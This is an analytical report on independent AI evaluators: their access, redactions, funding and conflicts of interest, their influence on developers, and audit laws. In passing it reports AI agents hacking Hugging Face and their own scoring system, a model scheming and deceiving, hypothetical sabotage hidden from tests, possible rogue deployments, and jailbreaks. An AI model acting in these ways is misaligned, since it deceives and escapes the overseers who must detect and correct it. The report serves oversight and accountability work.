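Evaluators can now describe the restrictions placed on them, which may be the most important improvement since 2025. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". Transluce will list what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. METR was able to say that Anthropic had redacted important evidence. Under OpenAI's older contract terms, a reader might not have known that anything was missing.

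A notice of this kind changes what a careful reader should believe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an evaluator has found something embarrassing. The developer removes important evidence from 80% of embarrassing reports, and from 40% of other reports to protect trade secrets. After a notice that important evidence is missing, the probability of something embarrassing is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.8}{0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.4}=\frac{0.16}{0.48}\approx33\%.$$

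The notice makes the reader more suspicious, but an innocent explanation is still twice as likely. If the developer redacted only 10% of the harmless reports, the same notice would raise the probability that it is hiding something to 67%. Readers therefore learn more from a notice when companies have few innocent reasons to redact. Notices also make redaction less attractive to a company with something to hide, because readers can see that something is missing.

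A notice can't replace the missing evidence. In the October assessment, METR said that much of what Anthropic had removed was open to several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion. Readers know they have to rely on METR's judgement, but that doesn't help them check it. The only good remedy is to show the full evidence to someone else who can judge it, such as a second evaluator or a government institute.

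An evaluator also can't disclose restrictions it doesn't know about. Transluce can report a refusal if OpenAI won't give it a document, but if nobody tells Transluce that the document exists, its list of refused requests will look complete. Talking freely to employees would help an evaluator learn about such documents, so limits on those conversations can make its account of other limits less reliable.

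The right to complain also does little if an evaluator is afraid to use it. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified but minor, it may let it pass, because public criticism might annoy a company whose cooperation it needs for its next assessment. The earlier four-company exercise had this weakness. METR added an explicit note only where it judged a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, and companies removed some interesting supporting details without any such note.

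### Access, data and computing power

An evaluator that can't get one resource from a developer may be able to use another instead, such as data in place of computing power. Suppose a model tries to sabotage its work once in every 20,000 tasks. An evaluator that can only run its own tests needs about 60,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. At $5 a test, this would cost $300,000. If the developer shared transcripts of two million tasks from its own use of the model, they would contain about 100 attempts. An AI system could search them all for $100,000, at five cents each.

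More testing may be no substitute for access to a company's records and saved models. If the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, only records of real use will reveal the sabotage, however many tests the evaluator runs. To find out when the behaviour began, the evaluator needs the versions of the model that the developer saved during training, because testing the final version can't show this. With 16 saved versions, it could find the first bad one in four rounds of testing by halving the range each time, provided the behaviour persisted once it had appeared.

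What an evaluator can find also depends on how the developer selects the data it shares. Suppose the developer shares 100,000 transcripts. A random sample of that size would contain about five cases of sabotage on average, and the chance that it contained at least one would be over 99%. But if the developer left out every transcript that its own monitor had flagged, and the monitor catches 90% of sabotage, the sample would contain half a case on average, and the chance that it contained at least one would fall to 39%. The developer might have left those transcripts out innocently, perhaps because its staff were already investigating them. An evaluator should therefore draw the sample itself, or at least learn exactly how the developer drew it.

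The OpenAI agreements give each evaluator different resources. METR can study saved versions, training records and monitoring records, which are very useful together but come from only one run. Apollo can look across training, testing and internal use, but OpenAI selects much of what it sees. Transluce will get many transcripts and free computing power, but must ask OpenAI for anything beyond the original terms. Even generous computing power wouldn't make up for OpenAI refusing to share the records an evaluator most needs.

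Skill is also scarce. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A team that doesn't know what sabotage looks like could search two million transcripts and miss all 100 cases of it.

### Money from donors, customers and buyers

METR gets most of its money from donors. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026, METR announced it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. With that much money, it can keep operating even if it angers any one company, and it could outbid many nonprofits for staff.

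The free tokens are harder to reconcile with this independence. Using them to test a developer's model seems reasonable, since an evaluator shouldn't have to pay the developer to do that. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and those are closer to a gift. If 25 researchers each used $1,000 worth a day on 250 working days, the gift would be worth $6.25 million a year. METR could probably afford that. Paying for the tokens it uses outside testing would remove one way for companies to put pressure on it, though it would leave less money for research.

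Some evaluators also sell or promote products. Apollo Research advertises a tool called Watcher on the same website as its evaluations, and Transluce lists Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave, under its products. Such tools can make evaluators better at their job, but they can also create conflicting incentives. A firm that sells software for monitoring AI agents gains if the public thinks those agents are dangerous, but it may not want to offend a developer that could become a large customer. Readers would need to know whether the developer is already a customer to judge which incentive is stronger.

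This problem is sharpest for Goodfire, whose staff will use Goodfire's own platform to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. The Information reported, according to Mowshowitz, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders aren't just waiting for OpenAI to buy them out, but its owners now know what OpenAI might pay. If staying on good terms raised the chance of a later $5 billion sale by one percentage point, it would be worth $50 million to them on average, a larger incentive than all but a few evaluation fees could create.

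Anthropic says that independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, METR's refusal of fees counts in its favour, but it depends operationally on Anthropic's equipment and internal tools. Accenture, which is investing heavily in joint work with Anthropic, would struggle to meet the Forum's stricter rule against doing other significant business with the developer.

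### Friends, former colleagues and shared beliefs

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks this understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be disqualified. Gyges argues that under the same rules, METR would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job.

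People also move between AI companies and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Miles Brundage led policy research there before starting AVERI, the institute behind *Frontier AI Auditing*. Joe Benton, who helped write Anthropic's 2024 research on testing models for sabotage, has since appeared on METR's staff list. Former employees know where to look for problems, and those who left because of safety concerns may be unusually willing to do so. But they may also trust old colleagues too readily, and an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason not to upset it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between an evaluator and a company. Cooling-off periods weaken the incentive to please a future employer, but they don't stop people from trusting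 old colleagues too readily.

Effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, connects many of the same people and funded much of the early research on the dangers of AI. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely associated with the movement, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. METR's current supporters include people who give on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. METR's ban on donations from company employees doesn't cover investors.

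These connections could bias METR in opposite directions. Friendship with Anthropic's staff might make it too trusting, while donors who fear AI might prefer alarming results. The two biases would not necessarily cancel out, because their strength could vary by question. For example, METR might accept an Anthropic manager's account of a security procedure too easily and still exaggerate the danger of AI in general.

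METR's defenders can point to its published work, in which it called Anthropic's argument about automated research weak and said how much evidence the company had removed from the October assessment. Its list of supporters now extends well beyond effective altruism and doesn't name Open Philanthropy. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. This answers the charge of secrecy well but only partly answers the charge of bias, since readers can't tell how much a disclosed friendship affected a conclusion.

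Banning everyone with ties to a developer would probably exclude many of the people best able to assess it. A more practical rule would apply to the people working on an assessment rather than to their whole organisation. METR, which lists about 25 technical staff and has a team of six at Anthropic, could keep anyone with a close friend, a former partner or a recent job there off that team. This gets harder as METR takes on more companies, because it must find another team without conflicts of interest for OpenAI while the first is still at Anthropic.

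## How much have evaluators changed what AI companies, buyers and governments do?

Evaluators have changed how AI companies test their models and describe the results. But it is hard to find a release, a purchase or a law that would clearly have turned out differently without an evaluator's findings. Many decisions came soon after a relevant finding, though the people who made them usually had other reasons too.

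The table grades the evidence in the main cases. Evidence is strong if the finding is clearly linked to the decision and other explanations look unlikely, moderate if the link is clear but an important step is uncertain, and weak if it consists of little more than timing.

| Finding or ranking | Decision it may have changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests (2025) | Which experiments OpenAI ran and how it reported them | Strong |
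| METR's review of Anthropic's argument about automated research (May 2026) | Two points of wording | Moderate |
| Apollo Research's warning about an early Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Whether to release that version | Weak |
| METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research (November 2026) | A delay in training Anthropic's next model | Weak |
| METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in (August 2026) | Pledges to take in embedded evaluators | Weak |
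| The same investigation | California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Weak |
| Research on a way around Claude's safeguards (June 2026) | The order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models | Strong, but an independent evaluator may not have done the research |
| Arena's ranking of chatbots | Which versions of their models developers submit | Strong |
| Rankings in general | Which models buyers choose | Weak |

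### Corrections to tests and reports

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and modify. Before the release, it estimated how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them to cause harm, and asked METR and other outside experts to review its method. According to OpenAI's 2025 article on external testing, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, running new experiments and clarifying its paper. It acted on 9 of the 12 that reviewers considered most urgent, but on only 2 of the other 10. This suggests OpenAI took the reviewers' priorities seriously, though it may just have agreed with them about what mattered. METR's *Updates* gives METR's own account of its recommendations and OpenAI's response, so readers don't have to rely entirely on the company.

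METR had a smaller effect on Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements about the section on automated research on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. It then wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one of the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. The appendix to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how they differ:

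- Anthropic had surveyed 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and wrote that none of them thought it met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to make this clear, so it dropped a criticism it had rated as significant.
- The survey asked what the model could do with "modest" improvements to its supporting software. Anthropic's report left out "modest", which made the result sound as if it also covered larger improvements. METR expected Anthropic to add the word, so it dropped a minor criticism.

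METR kept its other criticisms. Anthropic had contacted five of the 16 employees, who had at first given a more worrying answer, to clarify it. METR thought this could push people towards reassuring answers, though it had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed them hard. It also still concluded overall that the risk was very low but that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. METR's criticism was clearly the reason for the two expected edits, but METR didn't confirm that Anthropic had made them.

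Anthropic had gone further during an earlier review of its report on sabotage by the same model. It published the report on 11 February and sent METR a revised version on 3 March, before METR published its review. METR (2026) reviewed both versions and expected Anthropic to make the same changes to the public one. Anthropic may have had its own reasons for some of the changes.

METR may also have influenced a more important change, to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In its review of the automated-research section, METR complained that Anthropic had considered only full automation, when AI could speed up research dangerously while people still chose its direction. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold among the changes to the company's safety policy. The timing is consistent with METR's influence, but since 2024 the policy had mentioned a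 dramatic acceleration of AI progress, so METR didn't introduce the idea.

Developers influence evaluators' reports too. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. They made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. So when an evaluator and a developer agree in a published report, readers can't tell which of them changed its mind.

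### The four-company exercise

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. They also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which came out in May.

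The companies had no right to approve that report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR responded to their comments by making minor edits for accuracy or adding information. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required a company's approval before publication, so this was a gain in independence. Not every evaluator got the same terms immediately. Anthropic could still veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had started work before the company announced better terms.

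METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop. There is little public evidence about what the companies did in response. The private reports may have had more effect than the public one because they described each company's own situation, but outsiders can't see those reports and so can't compare them with the companies' later decisions.

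METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A second round could show whether the companies had become safer, but it would be hard to tell why. More capable agents could increase the risk even if a company had followed all of METR's advice, and a company could improve for reasons unrelated to METR.

### Releases and delays

The best-known advice against a release came from Apollo Research in 2025. After testing an early version of Claude Opus 4, Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version in May, publishing Apollo's advice in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.

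Anthropic appears to have followed Apollo's advice not to release the early version, but it said that its own tests had found similar problems. Developers also rarely release an early version unchanged. If there was only a 5% chance that Anthropic would otherwise have released this one, the advice can't have lowered that chance by more than 5 percentage points. The warning may also have made Anthropic work harder on the problem, but nobody has measured that effect.

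Some evaluations are unlikely to stop a release, whatever they find. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR had ten business days to test whether the model could greatly accelerate AI research. METR said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies. A worrying result might still have alarmed Anthropic's managers, but it would not have shown that the release broke the company's own rules.

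METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's progress probably did not make the company more likely to delay training its next model. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But he had already called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and gave the recent speed of AI's advance as his first concern. Anthropic's managers also had the underlying data before METR did.

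METR's work had a clearer effect on what outsiders believed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the same report called a speed-up greater than 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

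In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that METR's November report led many people to expect faster progress. One researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz hardly changed his own view because he already believed what the companies had said about their progress. An evaluator who confirms a developer's claim therefore most influences people who distrusted the developer, while the developer's own managers learn little from it.

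### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and the disclosure had consequences before any evaluator reported on the incident. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. On 8 August, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) cited these incidents as a reason to pass the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to license independent verification organisations. METR published its investigation on 26 August, so the investigation can't have inspired the bill, but it might still affect whether Congress passes it.

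OpenAI, METR and another outside firm all published reports on the rogue AI attack on Hugging Face on the same day (Forlini, 2026), which makes it hard to isolate METR's effect. One way to do so is to look for reactions to facts that only METR reported. Willison (2026) thought METR's biggest revelation was the number of agents involved, which METR put at about 1,200. If a later decision depended on that number, METR could claim some credit for it.

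Seventeen days later, the companies promised to take in embedded evaluators. On 12 September, Amodei gave the break-in as one of two reasons to slow AI development. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Amodei's essay mentioned that the agents had tried to hack the system scoring them, which METR had described in detail. But OpenAI's own report was also available by then, and Amodei's main argument for embedded evaluators was more general. However long Anthropic's safety reports were, he wrote, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

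METR may have influenced the pledges more by its example than by its findings. On 28 July it published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents and what access they might need. A few weeks later it spent six days working at OpenAI and published an unflattering report. This showed other companies that they could let investigators in. Sam Altman promised employee-like access on the same day as Amodei's essay. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the order of events.

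On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, presented its findings to the Senate in written testimony about the break-in and similar risks across the industry. Testimony can influence a law, but only a changed vote or bill would show that it had.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The state could have learned of the attack from OpenAI or Hugging Face, and it can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over internal records. METR's report may have helped the state's lawyers decide what to ask for. The report would matter more if the case depended on something that OpenAI had not disclosed itself.

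### The order that withdrew two models

The US government reacted much faster to a finding in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department required the company to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't easily restrict the models by nationality, so it disabled them for everyone.

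Fortune (2026) reported that the order was a response to research on a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. A cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research said its purpose wasn't offensive. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reported that the company examined the technique and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do the same things.

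The finding alone may not have led to the order. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If that is true, a company that responded differently to the same finding might have avoided an order. The department still seems unlikely to have acted three days after the launch if nobody had reported a jailbreak.

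It is unclear whether an independent evaluator supplied the research. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish the order when it issued it, and the public can't check the evidence. METR is an unlikely source because it had been studying a different danger. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 hard software tasks and concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

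The department also relied little on outside judgement. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after it was issued. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

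The research had enormous influence by the standards of AI evaluation, but outsiders can't judge whether it deserved that influence. Before the order, an independent evaluator could have checked the claim by trying the technique on Anthropic's models and on GPT-5.5, then told officials whether withdrawing the Anthropic models would take a dangerous ability away from anyone. This quick comparison might have prevented the order or given the government a better case for it.

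### What rankings change

Rankings have changed what developers do. Arena, one of the best-known, shows users answers from two unnamed models and asks which they prefer. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when Arena tested it. Meta would have had little reason to submit a special version if it hadn't thought the ranking mattered.

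*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Arena before it released Llama 4. Arena let developers publish only the scores they chose, which can raise the published score even if all the versions are equally good. If luck moves each score up or down by about 10 points (a standard deviation of 10), the best of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. A bond issuer creates the same problem when it asks several agencies for ratings and publishes only the best one.

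Developers can also train their models for the test. Singh and colleagues showed that training a model on Arena's conversations more than doubled its success rate on a similar test. Some of that training may make a chatbot more pleasant to use. But a friendlier tone doesn't help a company that wants a model to check contracts, and a higher rank may lead it to choose the wrong model.

The evidence about buyers is much weaker. A model that reaches first place is usually new, good and advertised by its developer, so its sales would probably rise even if nobody published a ranking. Rivals' price cuts are just as hard to interpret, since they may be responses to the better model itself rather than to its ranking. Artificial Analysis also publishes prices and speeds, so a buyer might use its website to find a cheaper model and ignore the overall ranking.

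Research on American colleges shows how to separate the effect of a ranking from the effect of the quality it measures. *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) found that a college that rose one place in the U.S. News rankings received about 0.9% more applications when the magazine listed colleges by rank. The same information about quality had no such effect when the magazine listed colleges alphabetically.

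Researchers could look for a similar effect in AI by studying near ties. When two models have almost the same score, luck largely decides which ranks first, much as it decided which companies fell just below ISS's cutoff. If the first-place model then tended to gain more customers across many such ties, the ranking would be the likely cause. The effect might be smaller than for colleges, because a business can try both models on its own work in an afternoon, which a student can't do with colleges.

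### Advice that companies did not follow

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually frank account, OpenAI said that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. It launched the update anyway because its formal evaluations and trials with users looked good, and it later called this the wrong decision. These testers were not independent evaluators, but an outsider with only a vague concern would probably have faced the same problem, because a company under pressure to launch can easily dismiss an impression that conflicts with its measurements.

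OpenAI did not act on half of the recommendations about gpt-oss, and some of them may have been too expensive for what they would have revealed. Outsiders would need to know OpenAI's reasons to judge whether each refusal was sensible. Publishing a short explanation for each rejected recommendation would help, and it would also encourage evaluators to make practical suggestions.

Decision-makers can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, had the power to request an outside review of the whole August 2026 Risk Report, including the sections on biological and chemical weapons. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so. METR later reviewed only two sections.

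### How to measure an evaluator's influence

Company announcements can't show how much influence evaluators have. A company can gain a reputation for caution by thanking an evaluator for changes it had already planned. It can also hide an evaluator's influence by blaming a delay on technical problems, so that customers never learn of a bad report. Evaluators have an incentive to claim influence, because donors like to see that their money has changed something. Even an honest manager may not know what the company would have done without an evaluator's report.

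A better measurement would start before the evaluator reports its findings. The company could write down what it plans to release and which faults it plans to fix, then give a sealed copy to someone it can't control, such as a government institute. Suppose OpenAI had already planned 4 of the 11 changes it made after the gpt-oss review. The reviewers would then have caused 7 of 22 possible changes, or about 32%, instead of the 50% that OpenAI's figures suggest.

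Evaluators could learn more about their influence by varying when they deliver their advice. An evaluator with 40 minor recommendations could send a random 20 immediately and the others a month later. If the company carried out 12 of the first group in that month and 3 of the second, which it had not yet seen, the advice probably caused about 9 of the 12 changes. Holding back urgent warnings would be irresponsible, so this method works only for problems that can safely wait.

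Releases are too rare to study this way. Suppose a bad report lowers the probability of a release from 90% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large effect, researchers would need about 32 decisions that followed a bad report and 32 similar ones that didn't. Collecting that many could take many years. It would be more practical for developers to state beforehand which results would stop a release, as Stein and colleagues recommend, and for someone outside the company to record whether they kept their word.

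The researcher should also check whether promised repairs work. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, and repeating the attacks six months later would show whether the companies had fixed them. To credit the evaluators with the repairs, the researcher would still need to know whether the companies had found the same vulnerabilities themselves.

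A fair measurement also has to include evaluations that changed nothing. If evaluators publicise only their successes, or companies can withdraw from an assessment without telling anyone, the remaining cases will make evaluators look more influential than they are. Governments could keep similar records of their own decisions. For the June order, an inspector could have used a confidential file to check who supplied the jailbreak research, what officials had intended to do before they saw it, and whether anyone had tested its claims.

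## What changes when the law requires or rewards an outside audit?

A law can give an evaluator influence even when its findings persuade no one. It may require companies to be audited, which guarantees evaluators work and perhaps access, though a company can still ignore what they find. It may offer a legal benefit for passing, such as help in defending a lawsuit, which gives the company a reason to want a good result. Or it may make other people's obligations depend on the result, for example by forbidding hospitals to buy a model that failed, even if they think the finding is wrong.

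### Bond ratings with legal force

Since the 1930s, American regulators have used credit ratings to limit which bonds banks may hold. They later used ratings to determine what money-market funds could buy and how much capital brokers needed. From 1975, the SEC kept a short list of agencies whose ratings counted under its rules, and other regulators later adopted it.

In February 2003 the SEC added a Canadian agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), to its list of recognized rating agencies. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found that bond yields, the returns investors demand for lending, then moved towards what DBRS's ratings implied. If ratings mattered only as information, the SEC's decision should have had little effect, because DBRS had already published its ratings. When DBRS rated a company one notch higher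 than the other agencies did, the company's yield fell by about 0.39 percentage points. On a $500 million bond, that would save the company almost $2 million a year.

The legal status of DBRS's ratings is a better explanation for the effect than increased investor trust after the SEC's approval. The effect was strongest near the line between investment-grade and speculative bonds, where many of the rules apply, whereas greater trust should have mattered across the whole scale. However, the evidence comes from a single agency.

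Legal status can also make an agency less careful. Opp, Opp and Harris (2013), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, model an agency whose high ratings give investors a regulatory advantage, such as permission to hold less capital. Suppose the agency rates 100 bonds, half of them good. Investors gain 10 from a good bond and lose 10 on a bad one, the agency can charge for everything they gain, and research costs 1 per bond. If a high rating also brings a regulatory advantage worth $y$, the agency earns

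$$\text{with research: } 50(10+y)-100 = 400+50y \qquad \text{without research: } 100y.$$

With no regulatory advantage, the agency earns 400 by doing research and nothing by rating every bond highly, because investors would know its ratings were meaningless. Once $y$ is above 8, it earns more by skipping the research. Investors still know the ratings are meaningless, but they pay for them because the rules reward high ratings. Opp and colleagues find that an advantage too small to make the agency skip research can make ratings more or less informative, but always increases the number of high ratings. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules.

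None of the main AI measures ties buyers' conduct to an audit in this way. deVadoss (2026) proposes a similar arrangement in *Conformance as a Distribution*, where businesses that distribute, insure or provide access to AI systems would enforce the rules by checking for a current audit record. Each record would expire after a set period.

A deployer could cheat by misdescribing how it uses the system. Suppose an AI agent fails at 1% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and the rules allow an overall failure rate of 2%. If 10% of its tasks are hard, it fails 2.9% of the time. A deployer that declared that only 2% were hard would get a tested failure rate of about 1.4% and pass. A cloud company that can see the real tasks could charge a penalty for the difference between them and the declared ones. deVadoss proves that a larger penalty reduces the possible understatement but that no finite penalty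 guarantees complete honesty. The supporting tests used only simulated data.

### A duty that employers could define away

A legal duty to be audited may achieve little, as New York City's Local Law 144 shows. Under the law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool with a much lower ratio, though doing so may break other laws against discrimination.

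Employers or tool vendors choose and pay the auditors, whom the city doesn't license. An auditor can't have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the company that uses or sells it. These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the auditor still depends on a client that can hire someone else next year.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit uses no tool, uses one the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law.

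Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8; a ratio below that is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. The tools may have been that fair. But an employer that received a bad result could also stop using the tool, or decide that the law doesn't apply because a person makes the final decision. The public would then see mostly good results, as investors do when a bond issuer hides its bad ratings.

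The city did little to find violations. New York State's comptroller (2025) reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. Candidates rarely know which tool rejected them, so complaints are a poor way to discover violations. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. When the staff made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, three-quarters went to the wrong place.

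Laws that apply to the largest AI developers can avoid part of this problem, because a regulator can identify those companies by their revenue and spending without asking how they use a particular tool. The regulator still has to notice when they don't comply.

### Who would control the auditors of AI companies?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether its framework and practices were good enough. The IVO has the more important job, because a company could pass the annual audit by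 fully complying with a weak framework.

The IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose a model is expected to bring $5 billion in benefits, and its worst plausible accident would cost $10 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of this accident at 1 in 10,000 would calculate an expected loss of $1 billion and pass the model, while one that puts it at 1 in 1,000 would calculate $10 billion and fail it. Honest experts could easily disagree by this much, so a developer could get a better result by hiring the more optimistic IVO.

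The bill would greatly improve on the access agreements that evaluators negotiated in 2026. Developers would have to give IVOs unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and could pay up to $1 million a day for refusing. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. Developers could still redact the published version to protect trade secrets and security, but officials could see the full report and decide whether a redaction went too far.

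A developer would have 14 days to explain how it was responding, and the IVO would then have a week to say whether the response was adequate. If the IVO thought a catastrophe might be imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The IVO would have less power in less urgent cases, because the bill lists fines for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or file reports, but none for rejecting its recommendations. Later regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

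Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties. Obernolte's office describes it as a single national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September.

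States have moved faster than Congress. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an annual outside audit of catastrophic risk, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. The federal FRONTIER Act could undo this if it passed, because it would override state laws that impose new duties on developers about auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50. Developers' federal duty to retain an independent verification organization (IVO) would begin a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one able to take on the work. If the department was slow to license IVOs, the Illinois requirement could end before the federal one began.

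Connecticut instead offers a legal benefit to companies that volunteer for an audit. A May 2026 law created a pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department can approve up to five independent verification organizations to check AI systems against the state's standards. Companies whose systems pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The pilot covers AI systems as well as the underlying models, so it could help a company that uses AI to screen job applicants as well as the model's developer.

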